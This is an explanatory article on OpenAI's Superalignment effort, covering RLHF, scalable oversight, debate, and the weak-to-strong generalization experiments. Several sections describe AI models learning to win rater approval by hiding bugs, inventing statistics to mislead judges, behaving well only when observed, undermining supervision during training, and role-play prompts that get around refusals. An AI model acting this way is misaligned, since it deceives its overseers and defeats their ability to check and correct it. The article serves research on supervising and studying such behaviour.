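# Superalignment: OpenAI's attempt to solve the supervision of AI systems smarter than people

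## Human feedback and the July 2023 announcement

In July 2023, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gave the name "superalignment" to the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. It set up a research team of the same name to solve the problem within four years, but the team lasted only until May 2024.

Alignment is an older and broader term than superalignment. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, explained it to readers of *Fortune* as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what humans want. Researchers tend to speak of intentions instead. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* how to build agents that act as their user intends. They left aside whose intentions should count and how to weigh one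 person's wishes against another's. OpenAI's team took on the remaining technical question of how to align one system with one user.

### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This training doesn't reward it for being truthful or following instructions. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. In its experiments, people without special expertise compared pairs of short stretches of behavior in Atari games and simulated robots. An agent could learn a complex new behavior from about an hour of a person's time, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

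*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The three steps of RLHF followed.

For each prompt, the contractors saw between four and nine answers from the models and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gave 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gave 36.

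The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the model estimates the probability that a rater prefers A as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability it assigns to the raters' actual choices.

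The last step trains the assistant against the reward model. The assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant toward answers that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew as the assistant drifted from the version trained on the contractors' examples. Without a safeguard like this, an assistant can find answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Leike and colleagues reproduced a clear example from an Atari game, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept earning more reward from that model while its real game score collapsed.

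Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with this method, to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. By August 2022, RLHF was OpenAI's main technique for aligning its released language models, according to the company's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

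People contribute to this process only by writing examples and ranking outputs. The last step used roughly 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the outputs in place of the raters. The result therefore depends heavily on the rankings, which are noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters whose rankings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers. Raters' preferences were also the main measure of the finished models, so an error that raters regularly miss can be rewarded in training and then rated highly in evaluation.

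### Earlier proposals for helping the human judge

Researchers worried about this dependence on human judgment well before ChatGPT, although at first their main concern was how much human time it would take. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used the phrase "scalable oversight" for cases where people can check a system's behavior but don't have time to do it often. Its example was an office cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot can't ask every time.

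Two years later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) raised a different worry, about tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a single person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge the work. The paper acknowledged that a person might judge by very long-run results, such as several years of economic growth, but an AI system would learn very slowly from such feedback. In the paper's proposed method, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the current AI system. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper for the next round. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and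 a fixed program did the splitting in place of a person. Training was stable in these experiments, but the paper left open whether people can break up real problems in this way.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in the same year. It keeps the three steps of RLHF but gives the rater AI assistants. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so other AI systems help the rater by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and following how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants with ordinary human feedback. Once trained, the novel-writing system can help people judge a still harder task. Leike and colleagues named as an important open question whether small mistakes by the early assistants would grow or shrink as more systems were trained this way.

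*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed a version of debate in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument until one side has no answer left, rather than survey every fact about both places.

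All of this depends on checking being easier than doing, an assumption Leike and colleagues made explicit. Debate depends on a more specific assumption, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question. They used computational complexity theory to argue that a judge able to check only short proofs could settle a far larger class of problems by watching two perfect debaters than by checking proofs alone. In their one, modest experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed over which pixels to reveal.

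By 2022 "scalable oversight" had taken on its present meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. OpenAI's researchers used it more for the remedy, meaning methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Bowman and colleagues worked at Anthropic, a rival laboratory, so OpenAI was no longer alone in its concern. They also tried a very simple remedy, letting people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard questions. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others concerned a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to deal with. People with the assistant beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores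 by up to 36 points. The trial had only five people on each task, and the researchers dropped the best performer from each group because that person needed too little help.

OpenAI adopted this line of thought in its August 2022 statement, which Leike, by then at OpenAI, wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They wrote that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes people can accurately evaluate what an AI system does. They named recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification as ways to overcome it, with the first as their main direction. They already had a model that wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who saw those comments found 50% more flaws. They also conceded that AI assistance might amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

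Work on these proposals has continued since the Superalignment team disbanded. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what researchers would have to show before debate could justify trusting an AI system that does research inside an AI company. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats accurate supervision of tasks too complex for people to check as an unsolved problem.

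### The announcement of July 5, 2023

OpenAI said little publicly about superintelligence before 2023. The word did not appear on the company's official blog from 2015 to 2022, according to *Superintelligence* (2023), published in the commentator's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. On May 22, 2023, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post in which chief executive Sam Altman and his cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defined superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", or artificial general intelligence. In a July 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained that a generally intelligent system performs well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as people do, while a superintelligent one would also be much more intelligent than people. The OpenAI post described the technical ability to make a superintelligence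 safe as an open research question.

Six weeks later, on July 5, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" The company said it had no solution, and that its existing techniques would fail because people could not reliably supervise such systems. It thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

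OpenAI said in a footnote that it targeted superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. It was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, so it chose to aim for the harder problem. This was a sensible hedge, because a method that worked only for human-level systems might soon be out of date if progress were fast. The drawback was that nobody had a superintelligent system to experiment on, and OpenAI proposed to study many of the problems on existing models. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview from the same month, Jan Leike told Filan that he pictured a system vastly smarter than humans, perhaps much faster as well, and able to work with many copies of itself.

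Leike was to lead the new team with Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who made the problem his core research focus. Leike had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences, the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling and the InstructGPT paper, so one of the people announcing that RLHF would not be enough had helped build it. The team was partly an existing group under a new name. Leike told Filan that OpenAI's alignment researchers had previously formed two groups, one working on the company's current models and the other on problems that had yet to arise. After ChatGPT's success, the first kind of work spread to other teams and came to occupy probably more than a hundred people. The second group became Superalignment.

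OpenAI set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, by mid-2027. Leike said the deadline was ambitious but felt achievable, and that the result would still come in time to be useful if AI progressed very quickly. OpenAI planned to do this mainly by building a roughly human-level AI system that would do alignment research itself, an idea also in the 2022 statement. The 2023 plan added more work on how models extend what they learn from human supervision to tasks people cannot supervise. It also included searching for bad behavior and inspecting models' internal workings. OpenAI had admitted in the 2022 statement that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, the fields that cover those two tasks.

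The most striking new element was the commitment of compute, the computing power available for training and running models. OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike calling this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. The exact wording matters because OpenAI later failed to keep the pledge. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported it as 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would have grown with the company, but the pledge covered only 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

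In another footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped the findings would at least help others to plan. Leike told Filan that the standard depended on outsiders because people find it easy to convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. He also wanted independent auditors, because his team was part of the company whose systems it would be judging. He said that OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

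This is a demanding but loosely defined test. OpenAI named no experiment that would count as a pass and no body that would decide. The community it hoped to convince was divided over how hard the problem was, as Leike said in the same interview.

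## Why human supervision might fail for systems smarter than people

OpenAI justified the new team mainly by claiming that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The July 2023 announcement spent only a few sentences on this, but Leike explained the reasoning at more length that summer to Filan and to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast.

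### From rater error to approval-seeking

RLHF rewards what raters approve of, which works as long as they can tell good work from bad. Leike thought they mostly could in 2023, because the tasks people gave ChatGPT weren't very complex. He expected this to change as models took on harder work, because raters don't improve as models do ("humans don't scale with AI progress", he told 80,000 Hours).

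Random mistakes by raters would do limited harm, because they roughly cancel out over thousands of comparisons and the reward model still learns which answers are better on average. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage. If raters always miss a certain kind of bug, an answer with that bug earns as much reward as a correct one. If the flawed answer is also easier to produce, or reads better, training makes it more common, even if neither the developers nor the model intends this.

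*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the Superalignment team's best-known paper, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read it all. Even then, people could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Tests would catch some failures, but not a security hole that opens only on an input nobody thought to try. Leike worried about this kind of flaw. Feedback from raters gives a model detailed information about which bugs people spot and which they miss, so a deceptive model could hide flaws where raters would miss them.

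Developers want a model trained on human feedback to learn "Don't write bugs", Leike said, but "Don't write bugs that humans find" fits the training data just as well. The two rules lead to different behavior only when a rater would miss the bug, and in those cases the feedback is wrong. A model that learned the second rule would be good at winning approval without doing what anyone intended.

This is also the least certain step. It gives a reason why training might fail to rule out approval-seeking, but it doesn't establish that a model will seek approval. Wiblin described a model whose trainers catch it lying nine times out of ten and accidentally reward it the tenth time. Some people expect such a model to pick up a general aversion to lying, as most humans do, while others expect it to become a sophisticated liar that tells the truth only when a lie would be caught. Leike replied that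 nobody knew and that researchers should find out by experiment.

### How a harder task changes what approval means

Raters' approval can become less reliable as tasks get harder, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose raters approve every model answer that looks right. On an easier task, 10% of the answers are right and look right, 5% are wrong but look right, and the rest are visibly wrong. On a harder task, only 2% are right, while 5% are still wrong but look right. The share of approved answers that are wrong therefore rises from 5 in 15 to 5 in 7.

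| Share of all answers (invented figures) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and looks right | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong, but looks right | 5% | 5% |
| Approved by raters | 15% | 7% |
| **Wrong, as a share of approved answers** | **33%** | **71%** |

The raters are just as careful on the harder task, where they reject 93 of every 98 wrong answers (95%), as on the easier one, where they reject 85 of every 90 (94%). Their approval is a worse guide on the harder task because far fewer answers are right, while about as many wrong answers are convincing.

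Now suppose training makes all approved answers more common in the same proportion, until the model produces nothing else. On the harder task, the share of right answers would rise from 2% to 29%, so flawed feedback can still improve a model a good deal. But the approval rate would rise from 7% to 100%, and a developer who looked only at ratings would think the system was perfect when it was wrong 71% of the time. Raters would be unable to detect any of the remaining errors. The outcome gets worse if raters slightly prefer convincing wrong answers to right ones, because training then shifts the balance toward the wrong ones. It also gets worse if a more capable model's mistakes are more convincing, which would raise the 5% share of convincing wrong answers.

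### An attempt to show the effect in practice

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real raters. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Then 35 people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the students approved the model's programs 14 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They accepted 47.9% of the incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests the students tried.

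The experiment that seemed to confirm this argument had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never saw the passage, so they could not check answers against it. The model being trained saw so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so it could not learn to answer correctly. When the three researchers corrected this in one of the question-answering set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the programming task, where the set-up had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

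The original figures are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The faulty set-up resembles supervision of a superintelligence in that the judge couldn't know the right answer. But a superintelligence would know more than its judge, whereas this model usually knew too little to answer. Even the resemblance is shaky, because when Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information again in a test with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the model still didn't trade accuracy for reward. They accepted that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and said this has already happened in commercial systems, though ones trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

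### Whether checking is easier than producing

A rater doesn't have to be able to do the work to judge it, which Leike told Filan was one of his main reasons for optimism. Choosing a good smartphone takes far less skill than building one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes less effort than doing the research. Computer science has many problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify, such as finding values that satisfy a long list of constraints. If most work is easier to judge than to do, people could supervise systems considerably more capable than themselves.

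Some of his examples support the point better than others. A phone buyer soon notices a slow processor but probably never notices a weakness in the encryption. Leike told 80,000 Hours that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades despite peer review, and he told Filan that people are notoriously bad at finding bugs in code. Confirming a particular bug that someone has pointed out is usually easy, but a reviewer of the million lines of code has to confirm that they contain no dangerous bugs at all, which can be harder than writing the code.

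Scalable oversight tries to make evaluation easier by having an AI critic point out possible bugs, so that the person only has to decide whether each one is real. Leike described a way to measure whether the critic fails to report flaws it can detect. Researchers train one copy of a model to tell flawed work from sound work, and ask another copy to write down the flaws it finds. If the first copy reliably recognizes flawed code but the second rarely mentions the flaw, the model has information that isn't reaching the human. OpenAI called this difference between the two copies' performance the discriminator-critique gap.

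Filan pointed out that this could reproduce the original problem, because people also have to train the critic and might train it to write criticisms that merely sound good to them. With its help, they would then become better at rewarding things that sound good. Leike called this an important and valid concern. He proposed to measure it by planting known flaws, or by training deliberately deceptive models, and seeing whether the assisted human caught them. His team had also found a limit to such help in preliminary experiments, where people who couldn't program didn't know what to ask when they tried to find problems in code with AI assistance.

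Early results from debate between AI systems were no more encouraging. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported experiments in which weaker language models stood in for the human judge. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, the judge did no better with a debate than without one. Stronger debaters made the judge much more accurate in only a few cases. Shah and colleagues thought the arguments were good but the judges were bad at assessing them, so they planned to train better judges. That may well work for model judges, but it would not show how well human judges would do.

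People can supervise some work beyond their own ability because most of the checking doesn't need a human judge. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, and several of the proofs were in a form that a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, could confirm. People don't have to follow such a proof to know that it is valid, even if the mathematics is far beyond them.

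Formal verification requires an exact statement of the problem. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the computer's language is the one mathematicians wanted, because a small error in a definition can make a deep question trivial. This usually means reading a short statement and the definitions behind it. Ordinary requests are much harder to state exactly. Leike noted that programmers mostly work from plain-language descriptions, which are vague enough that people can disagree about whether something is a bug. A machine could verify that a million lines of code meet a precise specification, but someone would first have to define completely what it means for that code to be safe and to do what the user intended.

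### Aligning only the next model

Leike also replied that people never have to supervise a superintelligence directly. He told 80,000 Hours that neither he nor anyone else knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps nobody alive could solve that problem. But he argued that people only have to align the next model, "GPT-N+1", which he considered substantially easier. If human researchers can do that, an aligned AI system as capable as they are should be able to do it too. It could then align its successor, which would align the next, until one of them worked out how to align a superintelligence.

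Leike thus accepted the argument from rater error for superintelligence, but he denied that anyone has to cross the whole gap at once. With a smaller step, the share of right answers in the invented example might fall from 10% to 8% instead of 2%, and 38% of approved answers would be wrong rather than 71%. The supervisor would then catch up before the next step.

The reply is convincing only if people can tell whether each step has worked. Leike said that at every stage researchers need to be confident that the new model is aligned enough to use for alignment research. Small doubts add up over many steps, so if each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeeded would be about 60%. A model with a hidden flaw might also pass it on, or do worse, since it would be helping to judge its successor.

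Supervision could also fail before any model is smarter than its supervisors. Leike asked Filan to imagine alignment research done by the equivalent of millions of virtual people. Nobody could read all of it, let alone give detailed feedback, and reviewers would miss important bugs. Aiming for a human-level system would narrow the gap in ability, but the system could still produce more research than people could check. The supervision problem would therefore arrive with the first AI system that did a large share of the research.

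### Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the same problem

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, four months before the Superalignment announcement, compared people overseeing a more capable AI system to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic thought human feedback might fall short because people don't know enough to give it accurately, because the system fools them, or because judging correctly takes too much effort to do often enough. It expected this to be "a central issue" and believed the only remedy was for AI systems to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them.

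Yet Anthropic listed scalable oversight as just one of six research areas, alongside mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally), rewarding models for sound steps rather than good results, understanding how models generalize, testing for dangerous failures, and studying effects on society. It also ranked these areas inconsistently. It wrote that scaling supervision may be the most promising approach for systems that exceed human abilities, but a few paragraphs later it gave almost the same praise to rewarding sound steps, for systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

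OpenAI was also more certain than Anthropic. It said its techniques would not scale, while Anthropic thought it possible that RLHF and its own variant, Constitutional AI, which uses feedback from an AI system following written principles, were already largely sufficient. Anthropic also considered the opposite extreme, in which nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people and the right response is to raise the alarm and perhaps halt AI development. A company that took all of these possibilities seriously had good reason not to rely only on supervision.

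Google DeepMind took a similar position. In August 2024 Shah and colleagues, who led its work on catastrophic risks, named three "big bets" for the previous year and a half. The first was amplified oversight, their term for scalable oversight. The others were interpretability and frontier safety, which covers testing whether models have dangerous abilities. Their standard for oversight was supervision as good as that of a human who completely understood all the AI system's reasons for its output, but they said even perfect oversight was "not clearly sufficient". By April 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) was also describing automatic monitors that should block an action, or flag it for review, whenever they could not confidently classify it as safe.

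Both companies agreed with OpenAI that human feedback would stop being enough, and both invested in the same kind of remedy, but neither treated that as the whole problem. OpenAI's plan also included interpretability and stress tests, but OpenAI gave the failure of human supervision as the reason the project had to exist.

### Other views of where the hard part lies

Shah and colleagues doubted that perfect oversight would be enough, citing goal misgeneralization. A model may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but leads to different behavior in new situations. Better raters don't solve this, since every judgment in training could have been correct. On this view, the hard part is how values carry over from cases people have checked to cases they haven't. OpenAI acknowledged the risk in a footnote to its announcement, listing favorable generalization among the assumptions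 that might break down.

Leike had come around to this question fairly recently. He told Filan that he had originally planned to avoid relying on generalization by having people check a random sample of the same kinds of tasks the model would go on to do. By July 2023 a group under Collin Burns was studying generalization directly, and Sutskever had also been pressing the question. The evidence from existing models was mixed. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in other languages from training examples that were almost all in English. ChatGPT learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, but users could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike said that nobody could explain why instruction-following generalized to other languages but refusals didn't generalize to role-play. He didn't expect ignorance of human values to be the obstacle, because a model that has read most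 of what people have written will know what they care about. He compared the danger to a very competent sociopath, who knows exactly what others want and decides not to do it.

Another candidate for the hard part is a model that deliberately deceives its trainers. Such a model would defeat even a perfect rater, because it would behave well whenever it was being observed. In the same footnote, OpenAI conceded that its techniques assume models can't successfully detect and undermine supervision during training, and that this too might stop being true. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quoted the footnote in full in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) and welcomed the company's admission that current methods would not scale.

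If its work on oversight went well, Anthropic expected its models to pass even very hard tests, but this could mean either that they were safe or that they were pretending to be. It thought that telling these cases apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. Leike saw much the same danger, and described his job as distinguishing a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to, when both behave identically under observation. He proposed keeping some tests out of training, so that no model could learn to pass them, and practicing on models deliberately trained to lie in pursuit of a harmless goal. He suspected that lying consistently is harder than it sounds, and thought such experiments could measure how much help a model needs to do it.

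These views mostly overlap with the argument from rater error. A model that learns "don't write bugs that humans find" has generalized badly, and a deceptive model is more dangerous when nobody can check its work. But the views differ on what would help. AI assistants that make raters more accurate would help a lot if rater error is the main problem. If the main problem is generalization or deception, a model trained with accurate raters could still behave badly once the checking stops.

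Some critics objected to the project's timing instead. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*, published that July, urged skepticism toward the team for drawing public attention to hypothetical risks. OpenAI had said that the team's work was in addition to its efforts on misuse, disinformation, bias and other more immediate problems. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) argues for starting now, but it includes a more technical version of the objection. Nobody can tailor a method to a superintelligence, because nobody knows how far, or in what ways, it would surpass human experts. This is a fair point against any detailed blueprint, but it is weaker against research on rater error, which needs only a task that is too hard for the rater. Such tasks already exist. Leike told Wiblin, for example,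 that he had no hope of finding every bug in a complicated piece of code.

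## The weak-to-strong experiment

The Superalignment team had no superintelligence to experiment on, so it built a scaled-down version of the supervision problem, in which a small AI model stood in for the human and a much larger one for the superhuman system. Burns and colleagues reported the results that December in the team's first paper. OpenAI released the code with the paper and offered $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems.

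### A small model as the supervisor

A large model trained on a small model's answers might learn to reproduce them, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead do better than the small model, because it has already learned a great deal from predicting text. If it can write complicated code, it has probably also learned how to tell working code from broken code. The small model's labels then only have to show the large model which of its existing abilities to use, rather than teach it the task.

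Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 70% of the time. A large model trained on these labels will learn a pattern that fits them. It can already tell praise from complaint, and that distinction fits 70% of the labels. If the small model's mistakes are random, no other simple pattern fits much better, so the large model ends up judging reviews well. But if the small model labels every long review negative, the large model can learn that rule too and repeat the mistake.

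Each experiment took three training runs on the same task:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, meaning that they trained it further on one particular task, using correct answers. This made it the weak supervisor. They used half of the examples for this and had the model label the other half, so the weak labels contained the mistakes it makes on examples it has never seen.
2. They fine-tuned a large model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
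3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. This is the strong ceiling, which shows what the large model can do when its supervision is perfect.

The researchers could set a ceiling only because they chose tasks with known answers. On a task that only a superhuman system could do, nobody would have correct answers for training a model or grading the student's work.

The language models all came from one series that shared GPT-4's general design and training text. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was the largest and used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. None of the models had gone through RLHF.

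### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 15 / 30 = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap. The PGR would be 0 if the student scored 60%, 1 if it scored 90%, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

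In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly named the object in 56.6% of the test pictures. The student was a classifier built on a much better vision model that had learned from pictures without labels. It scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore beat AlexNet by 7.6 points, compared with 18.3 points for the one trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of about 42%.

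PGR makes very different tasks comparable, but it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, although the student has gained only one point. When the gap is close to zero, PGR becomes unreliable. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a student beat its supervisor by 0.82 percentage points and scored a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor. A high PGR also doesn't mean that few errors remain. In the first example, the student that recovers half the gap still gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

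### The three settings

The first setting used 22 public datasets of language tasks, covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one statement follows from another. The researchers turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into several items, each with one candidate answer, and the model had to decide whether that answer was right. Yes and no were equally common as correct answers, so guessing would score 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the answer is right.

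For chess, the researchers used puzzles from the website Lichess. A model read the moves leading to a position and had to produce the best next move. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student. The test used 5,000 more. The models had already seen chess games in their original training, but the moves people played in those games were not always the best ones.

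The last setting was reward modeling, using the private data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each item was a conversation with two possible responses, and the correct answer was the one a human rater had preferred. The small model was trained to predict these preferences, and its predictions then became the labels for the large model.

Burns and colleagues often checked their results against the correct answers while developing their methods. A researcher who tries enough variations this way will find some that do well on the test by luck, so the team kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of the development work.

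### Plain fine-tuning on weak labels

The simplest method is to train the student on the weak labels with no special adjustment. Students trained this way outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, but the margin depended heavily on the setting.

Results were best on the language tasks. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about a quarter. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is encouraging if AI systems keep growing while their human supervisors stay the same.

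EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies openly available models, later repeated this part of the work with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. It used 25 datasets, including all of OpenAI's. Every model was almost perfect on four of them, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

Results on chess were mixed. PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. Some large students chose worse moves after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they did without fine-tuning.

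In reward modeling the students recovered only about 10% of the gap. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student.

### Why the reward-modeling result matters most

Reward modeling is the only one of the three settings that is a step in RLHF, where the reward model stands in for the raters. If the reward model could learn what its supervisors meant without also learning their mistakes, RLHF might keep working after the assistant became better than the people rating it.

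A PGR of 10% suggests this doesn't happen by default. Accuracy in this setting ran from about 60% to a little over 70%. If a supervisor scored 62% and the ceiling was 72%, a student that recovered a tenth of the gap would score 63%. By analogy, a superhuman model trained on people's preferences would judge answers hardly better than people do, even if it were capable of judging them far better.

Burns and colleagues tested only how accurately the reward models predicted raters' choices. They didn't train an assistant against them, so they couldn't show how much harm the remaining errors would do. They also left open why reward modeling went so much worse than the language tasks, though they suspected that comparing two chat responses is unnatural for a model trained only to predict text. The use of raters' choices as the correct answers may explain part of the gap. Raters often disagree,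 and a model trained directly on their choices can learn their particular tastes, which a small model's labels may not convey.

The PGR for reward modeling is not always near 10%. Le and colleagues used public preference data and had a model of about 1 billion parameters supervise one of 8 billion from the same family. Plain fine-tuning gave PGRs between 32% and 146% on six datasets. However, the ceilings were only about 2 to 5 points above the supervisors, a much easier gap to close. With a second model family, PGRs ranged from −89% to the 1,000% mentioned above.

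Le and colleagues also tested the students on preference data from other sources, where the gains often shrank. One student beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on new examples from the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.6 points on another dataset about helpfulness. This matters for superalignment because people could label only some kinds of behavior and would need the reward model to judge the rest.

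The task remained hard for people in another attempt, which used public chat data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of only 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97 with new methods, but one of these methods brought no significant gain at production scale.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Burns and colleagues tried three ways of improving on plain fine-tuning. One of them, bootstrapping, replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the strongest model. This directly tests the idea behind Leike's plan to align only the next model.

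The researchers tried it mainly on chess, where weak supervision worked much better when the gap between the two models was small. They put two models between the weakest and the strongest and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, and three increasingly large students have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the supervisor trained the largest student directly, with a PGR of 10%, that student would reach 26%. If the supervisor instead trained only the smallest student, and each student then trained the next, a PGR of 40% at each step would bring the three students to 28%, about 41% and about 56%. The largest student would then have recovered about 60% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling. In the real experiment, bootstrapping raised PGR most for the largest students. Their accuracy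 kept rising with size, whereas without bootstrapping it had leveled off.

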